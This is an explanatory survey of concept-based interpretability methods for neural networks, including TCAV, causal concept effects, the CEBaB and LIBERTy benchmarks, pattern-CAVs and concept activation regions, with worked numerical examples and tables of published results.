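| Rooms (pasted object) | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms (pasted object) | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
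| Rooms (pasted object) | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Faces (blonde hair) | 60% and 40% | 0.05 (estimate) | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Faces (blonde hair) | 99% and 50% | 0.18 (estimate) | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Faces (blonde hair) | 99% and 1% | 0.52 (estimate) | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that TCAV overestimates the importance of correlated concepts. Most of the rows can't show this, because causal effects and TCAV scores are on different scales. A causal effect is a difference in probability and is zero when the concept has no influence, but a TCAV score depends only on signs and is neutral at 0.5. A network that responds weakly but consistently to a concept should therefore have a TCAV score of 1.0 and a small causal effect. Even the bars with an effect of zero don't strictly contradict the TCAV scores, because TCAV uses logits, which can shift a little while the probabilities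 hardly change.

Comparing the three sets of bars for which colour had zero causal effect gives better evidence. TCAV gave colour no importance when the colours were evenly split, a score of 0.76 when the split was 60/40, and 1.0 when it was 90/10. The network's dependence on colour did not change, so the score must have followed the correlation in the pictures.

Within each dataset in the table, the TCAV score rises with the causal effect, but so does the observed difference, which anyone can calculate without looking inside the network. A stronger correlation in the training pictures generally made the networks rely more on the concept, so any measure of correlation would have put these networks in roughly the right order. The score and the effect also moved together for coloured handwritten digits. As Goyal and colleagues weakened the link between digit and colour, the effect, averaged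 over ten classes, fell from 0.094 to 0.058 and the TCAV score fell from 0.16 to 0.117.

### Generating the missing pictures

Ordinary photographs are harder to redraw than coloured bars, so Goyal and colleagues trained a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that generates pictures from a list of random numbers and labels for the class and the concept. In their simpler method, they generate two pictures from the same random numbers, one with the concept switched on and one with it off, and take the difference between the classifier's outputs. Averaging this difference over many pairs estimates the causal effect. Their other method starts from a real picture, infers the numbers that would produce it, and generates a version with the concept switched.

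On the bars, the simpler method's estimates were close to the true effect: 0.59 for the 99/1 split, where the true effect was 0.58, and 0.44 for the 99/50 split, where it was 0.39. The method that starts from real pictures gave only 0.30 and 0.04. The generator learns from the same biased pictures as the classifier, so it may fail to separate the concept from what usually appears with it, and draw a car instead of a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues accept that they can reduce confounding this way but probably not remove it.

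They suggest two checks. Changing the class itself should have a large effect, and in the digit experiment the effect was 0.152, compared with an expected maximum of about 0.2. Changing a randomly assigned dummy label should have no effect, and the effect was 0.003. These checks can reveal a problem, but passing them doesn't show that an estimate is right. For the faces, where no true effect was available, they compared their estimates with those from StarGAN, another generative model. The estimates agreed well, though both models could make the same mistake.

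### Restaurant reviews that people rewrote

With text, people can make the change themselves. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) took 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable and paid workers to rewrite them, changing one aspect and keeping the rest the same. The aspects were food, service, ambiance and noise, and each could be positive, negative or unmentioned. For example, if a review praised the lobster and the decor but complained about a rude waiter, a worker might rewrite it to say that the lobster was terrible. The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts. Five other workers labelled each aspect of each text, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the requested change.

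Abraham and colleagues trained four language models (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an older type called an LSTM) to predict a review's star rating. To find how a change to a review affected a model, they ran the model on both versions of the review and subtracted one list of class probabilities from the other. The difference is the effect for that review, and the average over reviews estimates the causal concept effect.

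Changing a review's description of the food from negative to positive raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, and the human raters' by 1.84. For service, the same change raised BERT's rating by 1.42 stars and the human raters' by 0.98. Service therefore affects BERT's predictions more than it affects the human ratings that BERT learned to predict. A method that gave 0.98 as the effect of service on BERT's predictions would be wrong, even though that figure is correct for the human ratings.

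Abraham and colleagues had to adapt TCAV, because it gives a score for a class of inputs, not a predicted change for one text. They used the raw sensitivity of each of the model's outputs to the concept vector and skipped the step that counts positive signs. They then applied the tanh function, which maps any number to between −1 and 1, to make the result comparable with a difference in probability. To get the concept vector, they trained a probe to separate reviews that mention an aspect, favourably or not, from reviews that don't.

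They measured three kinds of error. The direction error is one minus the cosine of the angle between the predicted and the true effect, so it is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a right angle. The size error compares only the lengths of the two lists of numbers, and the overall distance takes both direction and size into account. These are the results for BERT with five classes, where lower is better:

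| Method | How it predicts the effect | Direction error | Size error | Overall distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Subtracts two random outputs | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Approximate counterfactual | Finds another review with the desired aspects | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Observed difference | Compares average outputs with and without the change | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| S-Learner | Fits a regression from aspects to outputs | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
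| TCAV | Uses the sensitivity to a concept vector | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | Divides the output among several concept vectors | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| CausaLM | Trains a version of the model without the concept | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| INLP | Removes the concept from the activations | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Among the seven methods other than random guessing, TCAV came sixth for direction, last for size, and joint fourth for overall distance. Its direction error was no better than chance, at between 0.99 and 1.02 for every model and version of the task. The simplest method, which finds another review with the desired aspects, did better than most of the others, although it uses nothing from inside the model.

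Abraham and colleagues leave open why TCAV did so badly. Their figures suggest that the adapted method mostly predicted effects close to zero. When a prediction is zero, its size error equals its overall distance, and TCAV's values for the two are very close (0.78 and 0.82 for BERT with five classes, 0.30 and 0.31 with two). Near-zero predictions would also explain why TCAV looked much better on the two-class task. A clearly good or bad review often stays positive or negative when one aspect changes, so predicting almost no effect is frequently correct.

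The choice of concept vector probably contributed to the direction errors. A vector for "mentions the food" doesn't distinguish praise from complaint, but removing a mention of bad food raised BERT's average rating by 1.00 star, while removing a mention of good food lowered it by 0.82. TCAV also had no information about which change the worker had made, unlike the three methods directly below "random" in the table. A vector trained to separate praise from complaint, with its sign set to match the change, might have done better.

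That doesn't fully explain the result, because INLP had no information about the change either, and it had the lowest direction error for BERT, though it did no better than chance on GPT-2. CEBaB is therefore strong evidence against using a raw sensitivity to predict how rewriting a review would change a model's output. It is weaker evidence about the original TCAV score, which describes a whole class and which Abraham and colleagues did not test.

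### Newer benchmarks

Later work has questioned the benchmark's reference answers more than its results for TCAV. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) scored explanation methods on CEBaB by how closely their predicted effects matched those from the human rewrites. Having a large language model rewrite the review worked better than searching for a similar review with the desired aspects.

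In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue that this success came partly from how people made the benchmark. Human writers and language models both tend to make small edits to an existing text, so a method could score well by imitating human editing. Toker and colleagues also consider CEBaB's short reviews and four concepts too simple.

LIBERTy specifies in advance how the concepts influence one another. A program draws values for the concepts, and GPT-4o writes a text from them, using a template and some invented facts about the writer. To make the changed version, the program alters one concept and computes what else changes as a result. GPT-4o then writes the text again from the same template and facts, with no randomness in its choice of words. The three datasets cover nurses' risk of workplace violence, diseases described in forum posts, and job applicants' personal statements.

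Unlike the effects in the coloured bars, these effects can include indirect ones. In the job dataset, gender influences an applicant's education and work experience, so changing the gender can change those too, and the measured effect includes everything that follows. Finding out whether a model responds to gender itself requires a comparison that keeps education and experience the same.

On LIBERTy, the ranking reversed. The best method searched for the most similar text with the desired concept value, using a network trained for the same task to judge similarity. It averaged 0.74 out of 1 for putting two changes in the right order of effect, against 0.49 for rewriting by a language model. Toker and colleagues tested TCAV only in combination with ConceptSHAP, and only for ranking concepts across a whole dataset. In each of the two rankings they print, the combination got one of the top three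 concepts right. The newer benchmark therefore gives no reason to rate concept vectors more highly, but it doesn't test TCAV alone, and it relies on artificial text, which may express concepts differently from how people do.

*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) adds a check after each rewrite to make rewriting by language models more reliable. In its example, a language model has to change the texture of a papaya in a sentence but keep the colour, then label the new sentence to check that only the texture changed. This should catch many unintended changes, but a model that confuses two concepts when writing may confuse them again when checking.

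### A wrong score and a missing mechanism

The coloured bars support the complaint that a confounded score mismeasures a network's dependence on a concept. Researchers can fix that without learning anything about components. They can balance the example pictures, as Storås and Sundgaard did with signs of eye disease. In a layer that has discarded colour, a colour probe trained on equal numbers of vertical and horizontal bars in each colour would do no better than chance, and the significance test should reject its vectors. Alternatively, researchers can change the input instead of using a vector.

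However, even a correct causal effect gives no information about a network's components. Goyal and colleagues present it as an advantage that their method needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on any black-box classifier. Two networks that multiply the same numbers in different ways, as in the earlier example, must therefore have the same causal concept effects. TCAV at least identifies a direction in a layer. Replacing it with a causal concept effect gives a better measure of the concept's influence but loses that small piece of information about the inside of the network.

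Goyal and colleagues answer this by treating the causal effect as "a form of explanation in and of itself", citing Woodward, for whom an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed under other conditions. For some purposes, knowing the causal effect is clearly enough. Toker and colleagues found that changing an applicant's gender changed GPT-4o's assessment about half as much as that of a smaller model, DeBERTa, trained on the same kind of data (0.208 against 0.432, summed over the possible ratings). An employer could act on that difference without knowing anything about either model's components, and GPT-4o's are not public.

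Woodward's standard also shows why one might want more than a list of causal effects. A concept that raises the output for half the pictures and lowers it for the rest can have an average effect of zero. Individual effects, like those in CEBaB, would reveal this, but they can miss a concept that has a substitute. Suppose a network calls an animal a zebra if it has either stripes or an upright mane. If a picture shows both, removing either one alone changes nothing, so each has an effect of zero, but removing both changes the answer. One could test combinations of concepts, but 20 concepts have over a million combinations. Someone who knew that the network computes "stripes or mane" could predict all these results without testing each one. So even on Woodward's account, knowing the mechanism can be worthwhile because it lets one answer a range of what-if questions.

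### Which claims each kind of evidence supports

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association (whether two things occur together), intervention (whether changing one changes the other), and counterfactuals (whether changing one would have changed the other in a particular case). Evidence at one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher level. In *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, Gupta and Narayanan (2024) mention an earlier survey that sorted concept-based explanations by these levels.

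*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the hierarchy to interpretability research as a whole. Its main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations, researchers can say that refusal is readable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they can say that this intervention affects refusal under the conditions they tested. They can't say that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or assume that the intervention will work against new ways of tricking the model.

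The same reasoning applies to the methods discussed so far:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts "green" from a layer | Something that goes with green is readable there | The network uses colour |
| The sensitivity to the "green" vector is positive | A small step along this vector raises the logit for this picture | Painting the bar green would raise it |
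| The causal concept effect of green is positive | Making bars green raises the output on average | It would do so for this bar, or a particular component is responsible |
| One rewritten review gets a lower rating | This change would have lowered this review's rating | Other reviews would respond in the same way |
| Removing a component changes the output | The component matters for the inputs tested | No other component could do its job |

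Only the link between TCAV's vector and its label is purely correlational, although Goyal and colleagues describe the whole method that way. In the coloured bars example, the mistake comes from reading a true statement about the vector as a statement about colour.

Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without specially controlled data. This seems too strict for a network's own activations, since anyone with the weights can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and observe the result. Counterfactual claims about concepts are harder to verify because somebody has to decide what the same review would have been like if the food had been better. CEBaB and LIBERTy use different methods for this.

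Evidence about components has gaps too. Joshi and colleagues point out that if changing a group of components shifts a model's behaviour, other components may produce the same shift, so the experiment doesn't show that the group is necessary or unique. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models, they found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They judged this largely from verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use loosely, so the figure reflects the field's wording as much as its findings.

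## Synthetic images: whether the concept vector matches the network's own representation

With the coloured bars, a probe could find the wrong direction because colour and orientation were correlated in the pictures. Balancing the pictures removes only part of the problem. A linear classifier learns the weights that best separate pictures with the concept from pictures without it, and those weights may not point in the direction the activation moves when someone adds the concept to a picture. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two directions can differ widely, because a classifier also uses its weights to cancel noise.

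### How cancelling noise can reverse the sign

Suppose a layer computes a₁ = s + n and a₂ = n. The concept signal s is 1 for a striped picture and 0 for a plain one. The noise n is anything else that varies between pictures, such as brightness. The rest of the network computes the zebra logit as h = a₁ + 2a₂. Here are four pictures:

| Picture | s | n | a₁ | a₂ | a₁ − a₂ | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
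| Striped, bright | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Striped, dark | 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −5 |
| Plain, bright | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Plain, dark | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | −6 |

No threshold on a₁ separates striped pictures from plain ones, because the dark striped picture has a lower a₁ than the bright plain one. Subtracting a₂ from a₁ cancels the brightness and leaves s, so the best linear classifier has weights (1, −1). But adding stripes to a picture raises a₁ by 1 and doesn't change a₂, so the signal direction is (1, 0).

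The gradient of the logit is (1, 2). Its dot product with the signal direction is 1, which is correct because stripes raise the logit by 1 in both bright pictures (from 6 to 7) and dark ones (from −6 to −5). Its dot product with the classifier's vector is 1 − 2 = −1, or about −0.71 after scaling the vector to length one. The TCAV score is therefore 0 with the classifier's vector and 1 with the signal direction.

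The sign reverses because a step along (1, −1) raises a₁ − a₂ by 2, so s rises by 2, but lowers a₂ by 1, so n falls by 1. Since h = s + 3n, the logit gains 2 from the stripes and loses 3 from the brightness, a net change of −1. As with the coloured bars, the usual significance test would not reveal the error.

Researchers who study brain scans had already found this problem in linear classifiers, and Pahde and colleagues borrow their solution. They predict each number in the activation from the label, rather than the label from the activation. For a concept that is either present or absent, the resulting vector, which they call a pattern-CAV, is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. In the table, that gives (1, 0) − (0, 0) = (1, 0), the signal direction.

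A classifier's vector also depends on the scale of each number in the layer. Suppose the signal direction is (1, 1), the noise is equal in all directions, and the classifier's vector is also (1, 1). If the first number is then multiplied by 10 in every picture, the signal direction becomes (10, 1), but the classifier's weight on the first number shrinks to a tenth, so its vector becomes (0.1, 1). The angle between the two is about 79 degrees. The difference of averages also becomes (10, 1), so it still matches the signal. Rescaling the numbers before training helps the classifier, but in Pahde and colleagues' tests it still matched the signal direction less well than the difference of averages did.

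Those tests used pairs of pictures that differed only in the concept, and took the difference between the two activations as the true direction for that pair. The pictures were skin photographs with and without a pasted timestamp, hand X-rays with normal and raised brightness, and artificial birds. In all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, the difference of averages was closer to the true directions than the classifier's vector, but the classifier more accurately identified which pictures had the concept.

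The match with the true directions is partly arithmetic, because the average of the pairwise differences is itself a difference of averages. Retraining the network provides more independent evidence. Pahde and colleagues pasted a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma pictures in the training set, and VGG16 learned to rely on it. Its accuracy was 82% on clean test pictures and 28% when every test picture had a timestamp. They then trained it further while penalizing its sensitivity to the timestamp vector. Accuracy on the timestamped pictures rose to 37% with the best of four classifier vectors and to 69% with the difference of averages, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only to 80%. The advantage was less clear in ResNet18, where the difference of averages did best with timestamps but lowered clean accuracy from 84% to 76%, and a classifier vector did better on the X-rays.

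The difference of averages has since spread to other methods. *ConEx* (2026), which makes saliency maps for concepts, uses it and cites earlier work that found it more robust than a classifier. But it doesn't protect against confounding. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that if the concept's labels are correlated with other concepts, the vector points to a mixture of them. The coloured bars are an extreme case. In a layer that keeps only orientation, let V be the average activation for vertical bars and H the average for horizontal ones. If 90% of green bars are vertical and 90% of red bars are horizontal, the average for green minus the average for red is

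(0.9V + 0.1H) − (0.1V + 0.9H) = 0.8(V − H)

The vector labelled "green" is again just the direction for "vertical".

### Birds with one part that matters

Measuring how much the choice of vector affects TCAV scores requires a network known to depend on the concept. Pahde and colleagues used FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-drawn birds assembled from beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings. They made ten classes, each defined by one part, either a yellow beak in one of four shapes or wings in one of two shapes and one of three colours. They chose all other parts at random for each picture, so a network could recognise a class only by its defining part.

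They drew 500 training pictures and 100 test pictures per class and trained VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0. For each class, they calculated the TCAV score of the defining part at the last convolutional layer. They then averaged the score's distance from 0.5, which can be at most 0.5, over the ten classes. Concept vectors computed as a difference of averages reached this maximum in all three networks. Concept vectors from four kinds of linear classifier reached it in ResNet18 but not in VGG16 or EfficientNet-B0.

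The perfect results for ResNet18 may mean very little. In an ordinary ResNet18, only averaging and a linear step follow the last block of layers, so the gradient of a logit with respect to that block's output is the same for every picture. *Explaining Explainability* avoids such layers because any single vector has a TCAV score of exactly 0 or 1 there. If Pahde and colleagues took the activations from that block's output, even a random vector would have reached 0.5 on their measure. They instead attribute the results to ResNet18's sensitivity being spread over the whole picture, which makes noise in irrelevant regions matter less.

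In VGG16, the classifier's vector for one of the wing concepts gave a sensitivity with the wrong sign. Pahde and colleagues mapped how much each region of the picture contributed to the sensitivity. With the difference of averages, the wings made a clear positive contribution. With the classifier's vector, negative contributions from noise elsewhere outweighed the positive ones, so the total implied that the wings counted against the class they define. This is the same kind of error as in the example with s and n, but in a trained network.

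The distance from 0.5 can hide such errors because a score of 0 counts as much as a score of 1, so a vector with the wrong sign for every picture in a class would have had a perfect result. The measure could therefore overrate either kind of vector, although the difference of averages had the right sign in the examples that Pahde and colleagues show. FunnyBirds is good evidence that a classifier's noise cancelling can distort a TCAV score, but weaker evidence of how often this happens in practice, since real photographs rarely have a single part that matters.

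### Layers that disagree

Even a vector that matches the signal in one layer may not match it in the next. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues studied this and two other properties of concept vectors in *Explaining Explainability*. To know which concepts each class depended on, they made a dataset called Elements. Each picture contains four objects that vary in colour, shape and texture, and the classes are combinations such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares". A picture can belong to several classes. Their main network was right 99.98% of the time on new pictures, so it must have been mostly using the concepts that define the classes.

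The paper first proves that two vectors in different layers can have exactly the same effect for every input only if the calculation between the layers is linear, apart from a possible part that repeats with each step along the vector. Many networks break this condition by replacing negative numbers with zero between layers. Suppose a concept vector adds 2 to a number in the earlier layer. If that number was 1, the later layer's number rises from 1 to 3. If it was −1, the later number rises from 0 to 1, and if it was −5, the later number stays at 0. These increases are 2, 1 and 0, so no single vector in the later layer can match all three.

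Exact agreement for every input is a strict standard, so it's more useful to know how often the TCAV scores lead to different conclusions. In Elements, crosses appeared to make the network more likely to report a solid red square according to one layer's score, but less likely according to the next layer's. Probes recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy in both layers. In ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, "striped" raised the logits for tigers and leopards at one late layer but had no apparent influence on them in the earlier layers tested.

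To measure this, Nicolson and colleagues counted the share of layers in which a concept's score was above the average score for random vectors:

layer consistency = | 2 × (share of layers above − 0.5) |

The result is 1 if all layers agree on the direction, 0.5 if three out of four agree, and 0 if they are evenly split.

| | Elements | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Average consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
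| Share of cases at or below 0.5 | 23% | 14% |
| Share of cases at 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

An analyst who tests one layer will therefore usually get the same direction as in most other layers, but in a sizeable minority of cases the result could depend on which layer they choose. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the scores disagree because different layers represent different aspects of a concept.

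### Red triangles

A vector for one concept can also partly represent another, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. They trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, all colours and shapes combined freely. In the second, only triangles could be red, though triangles could also be blue or green. In the third, every triangle was red and every red object was a triangle. They measured the cosine similarity between the vectors for "red" and "triangle". The vectors had no positive association when colours and shapes combined freely, and a small one when only triangles could be red. When red and triangle always went together, the two vectors were nearly as similar to each other as repeated vectors for the same concept.

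Concepts that exclude each other tended to have vectors pointing in partly opposite directions. The vector for "red" therefore also stands for "not blue" and "not green", and a positive sensitivity to it could come from any of the three.

In the free version, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers for the class "striped triangles". When only triangles could be red, "red" also had a high score. Nicolson and colleagues call this misleading because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained a striped triangle, including blue and green ones that it would have missed if it required red.

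But the network might still have used red as extra evidence. If only triangles are red, any red object must be a triangle, so letting red raise the logit a little would cause no mistakes in these pictures. Even a tiny consistent effect would make the TCAV score high. It would help to test the network on a striped red square, which it never saw in training. If changing the square from blue to red raised the logit for "striped triangles", the score for red would have been at least partly right.

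Replacing the classifier with a difference of averages wouldn't solve the problem. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) points out that both methods fit each concept's vector independently of the others.

### Stripes on the left

Convolutional layers have a list of numbers for each region of the picture, so a concept vector does too. Nicolson and colleagues map the length of each list in the vector and call these lengths spatial norms. The average map was even when the example pictures had the concept in all positions. When the concept appeared only on the left, the vector was large on the left and close to zero elsewhere. A vector like this labelled "stripes" actually represents "stripes on the left", and TCAV then hardly tests the rest of the layer.

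In a network that had learned the class "striped triangles on the left", vectors for stripes and triangles on the left had high scores, while vectors for the same concepts on the right often scored no differently from random ones. Analysts can therefore create position-specific vectors to test whether a network treats a concept differently depending on its position. To avoid this position dependence, *Probing the Probes* (2025) proposes changing how probes are trained so that they are insensitive to the position of features.

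### Applying the checks to skin cancer

Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, checking that the vectors for related concepts relate to one another as expected, and looking at the spatial norms. They demonstrate these checks on a ResNet-50 that recognises melanoma, using 12 expert-labelled clinical concepts, such as regular and irregular streaks.

With random pictures for comparison, the probes recognised the clinical concepts only 50–65% of the time, barely better than guessing. Comparing each concept with pictures that lacked it raised this to 60–75%. The TCAV scores looked reasonable because most agreed across layers and irregular signs scored high for melanoma, as a doctor would expect. But the vectors for "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures" were more similar to each other than to any other concept's vector, although they should point in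 different directions. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of clinical vectors can give meaningful scores.

The similarity probably arises because both concepts involve visible blood vessels and both comparison sets lack them, so each vector may mostly represent the presence of visible vessels. Training a classifier to separate regular from irregular vessels, as with the relative CAVs for hair colour, would test the difference that matters to a doctor. Without the check on related concepts, an analyst might easily have accepted these scores because they agreed with medical practice.

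The checks also gave information about possible sources of error in the photographs, such as rulers. The score for "ruler" was above that of random vectors in one layer and below it in another, although the two probes' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. There is no good reason to prefer either layer, so it's unclear whether rulers make this network more or less likely to report melanoma.

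### Taking a finite step

TCAV approximates the later layers as linear, and every vector so far assumes that the concept moves all activations in the same direction. To avoid the approximation, Pfau, Young and colleagues propose robust concept activation vectors in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*. They take a finite step and calculate

s(x) = p(f(x) + αv) − p(f(x))

where p is the probability of the class, v is the concept vector scaled to length one, and α is the size of the step, normally 10. In the saturated network from earlier, where the derivative is zero, a large enough step against the concept's direction would lower the logit.

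Pfau and colleagues tested their method on microscope pictures in which they had increased the contrast of cancerous tissue, so that the network would learn to use contrast as a sign of cancer. They then changed each picture's contrast by 3% and recorded the change in the network's output. For two randomly chosen pictures, their method correctly identified the one for which the output was more sensitive to contrast 83–92% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 45–70% for TCAV sensitivity. On pictures of clothes with artificial textures, their method was correct 64% of the time and TCAV sensitivity 53%.

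They attribute the improvement to the finite step, but their figures suggest another reason. In a layer where TCAV was right 45% of the time, the robust method was still right 81% of the time with a step of only 0.1. The average response was also a hundred times larger with a step of 10 than with a step of 0.1, as one would expect if the later layers were close to linear over that range. The advantage may come mostly from the robust method's scores being changes in probability, as the correct answers were. The TCAV score in this comparison was a cosine, which ignores the length of the gradient.

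Pfau and colleagues also replaced TCAV's t-test. They shuffle the labels of the example pictures, train a vector on the shuffled labels, and repeat this 500 times. A concept passes only if few of the shuffled vectors score as far from neutral as the real one. They chose colour for aprons and texture for great white sharks as examples of concepts that should fail. With the t-test, TCAV gave significant results in every layer, while their method gave none after correction for multiple tests. TCAV's results are false positives only if the network ignores those concepts, which nobody had verified.

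For the shark textures, before that correction, they also tested the two changes separately:

| | t-test | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV sensitivity | 100% significant | 60% significant |
| Finite step | 93% significant | 13% significant |

The stricter test helps more than the finite step, and using both gives the largest reduction. An analyst could easily add the shuffled labels to ordinary TCAV.

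The method doesn't correct a bad vector. In the example with s and n, a finite step along the classifier's direction (1, −1) would lower the zebra logit, just as the derivative predicts. The method also can't help if no single vector is right for all pictures. Pfau and colleagues measured how well one direction could reproduce the changes in activation caused by altering the concept in each picture. In the last layer they tested, the figure was 84% for contrast but only 44% for the textures, which probably explains why their method did worse on the clothes.

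### Regions instead of directions

*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) drops the assumption that a concept has one direction. Its example is a network that distinguishes tigers, zebras, lions and cows. The network's last layers must make these four classes linearly separable, but they need not make striped animals linearly separable from plain ones. Suppose the tigers' activations gather around (1, 1), the zebras' around (−1, −1), the lions' around (1, −1) and the cows' around (−1, 1). A flat boundary can separate each class from the other three, but none can separate the striped animals from the plain ones, as in the earlier example with the same four points. The average activation is (0, 0) for both groups, so the difference of averages is zero and gives no direction for stripes.

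Crabbé and van der Schaar instead train a classifier that compares a new activation with nearby examples. The activations it labels as striped form the concept activation region, which can consist of separate clusters, such as one for tigers and one for zebras. In tests on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of birds, the classifier recognised concepts more accurately than a linear probe, especially in later layers.

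In place of the TCAV score, they use the share of a class's inputs whose activations lie in the region. They compared both scores with the share of inputs in each class that show the concept according to human labels:

| Dataset | Correlation for regions | Correlation for TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

Concept activation regions clearly match the labels better, so they improve the detection of a concept in a layer, but they don't test whether the network uses it. Their score includes neither the logit nor its gradient, so it lacks the link to the output that distinguishes TCAV from a probe. If nearly all zebra pictures lie in the region for stripes, the score is close to 1 even if the later layers ignore stripes. TCAV is supposed to measure how the logit responds to a concept, so a low correlation with the labels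 isn't necessarily a fault. For example, knowing that crows don't have yellow wings doesn't tell us how the crow logit would respond to yellow.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also tested a network that predicts whether a patient will die of prostate cancer. Doctors grade these cancers from 1 to 5. The network's inputs did not include the grade, but they did include the two scores from which doctors calculate it. Classifiers could read the grade from a late layer with 90–100% accuracy, which shows only that this information is still present in that layer in a form that classifiers can easily use.

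### Where a layer stores a concept and what reads it

None of these repairs identifies the components that compute a concept. In the example with s and n, the difference of averages shows that stripes change a₁ and not a₂, but it doesn't show how the earlier layers compute s.

It also does not show how later layers use the signal. A later neuron that computed a₁ − a₂ would respond only to stripes, and a network that had to detect stripes might well contain one. But the classifier finds the weights (1, −1) whether or not such a neuron exists. The logit h = a₁ + 2a₂ does not use this difference. Stripes raise the logit only because they raise a₁, which the network adds to brightness without separating the two. To find out whether a real network separates them, researchers would have to examine the layer's outgoing weights and change or remove the neurons they feed into.

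## One network, different example images: how far the answer depends on the examples

Conceptual sensitivity is the dot product of a gradient and a concept vector. The gradient depends only on the network and the picture it is classifying. The vector depends on the network and on which pictures the analyst uses to define the concept and which she compares them with. If an equally reasonable choice of pictures would have given a different answer, the answer depends partly on her choice as well as on the network.

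Changing only the comparison pictures can change the TCAV score a lot. In the layer with two numbers, striped pictures had an average activation of (3, 1) and random ones (1, 1), which gave the vector (1, 0) and a score of 0.8 for five zebra pictures. Suppose the analyst compares the same striped pictures with a set whose average is (1, 3). The difference is now (2, −2), or (0.71, −0.71) after scaling to length one. Since the logit is a₁ × a₂, the sensitivity becomes 0.71 × (a₂ − a₁). This is positive for only one of the five zebra pictures, C, so the score falls to 0.2.

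### Two image collections and one scene classifier

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), looked for this effect in a real network, a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They explained it twice, once with each of two collections of photographs in which people had labelled objects and their parts: ADE20k (19,733 photographs) and Pascal (10,103).

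Their simplest method fits a logistic regression that predicts the network's answer from the human labels, with a penalty that keeps the number of concepts small. The concepts with the largest coefficients are the explanation. Here are four of the ten randomly chosen scenes they list:

| Scene | Explanation from ADE20k | Explanation from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
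| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |

"Plaything and road" is a useless explanation of how a network recognises a hockey arena. The regression can only use concepts labelled in the image collection, and if few of the images resemble a hockey arena, the explanation will consist of whichever labelled concepts happen to occur with that prediction. But this method doesn't use the network's activations, so the hockey example doesn't show that TCAV has the same problem.

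Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried NetDissect, which labels individual neurons with the concepts that activate them strongly. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels when the example images came from ADE20k rather than Pascal. One was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Most of these disagreements can't be explained by a neuron responding to both concepts, because the score for the other collection's concept was usually below the method's threshold. So a researcher who starts from components still depends on the choice of example images, because she needs them to say what each neuron stands for.

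For TCAV, the two collections' vectors for 32 concepts had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08 (0.078 in the paper's text and 0.087 in a figure), or an angle of about 85 degrees. The similarity for "rock" was slightly negative. Yet on pictures from their own collections, the probes ranked a picture with the concept above one without it about 90% of the time.

Two good probes can point in nearly perpendicular directions because each cancels the noise in its own pictures. Suppose a layer computes a₁ = s + 5n + 5m, a₂ = n and a₃ = m, where s is 1 for a picture with a rock and 0 for one without, and n and m are two kinds of noise, such as brightness and clutter. The best probe has weights (1, −5, 0) for a collection where n is the only noise that varies, and (1, 0, −5) for a collection where m is. Each probe recovers s exactly on its own pictures, but their cosine similarity is 1/26,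 or about 0.04. Adding a rock moves the activation along (1, 0, 0) in both collections, so the network represents rocks the same way in both.

Such vectors may or may not give different TCAV scores. If the logit is a₁, both give a positive sensitivity. If it is a₁ + a₂, the sensitivity before scaling is 1 − 5 = −4 with the first vector and 1 with the second, so the TCAV scores are 0 and 1. The low similarity that Ramaswamy and colleagues found therefore means that TCAV scores could disagree, but it doesn't show how often they do.

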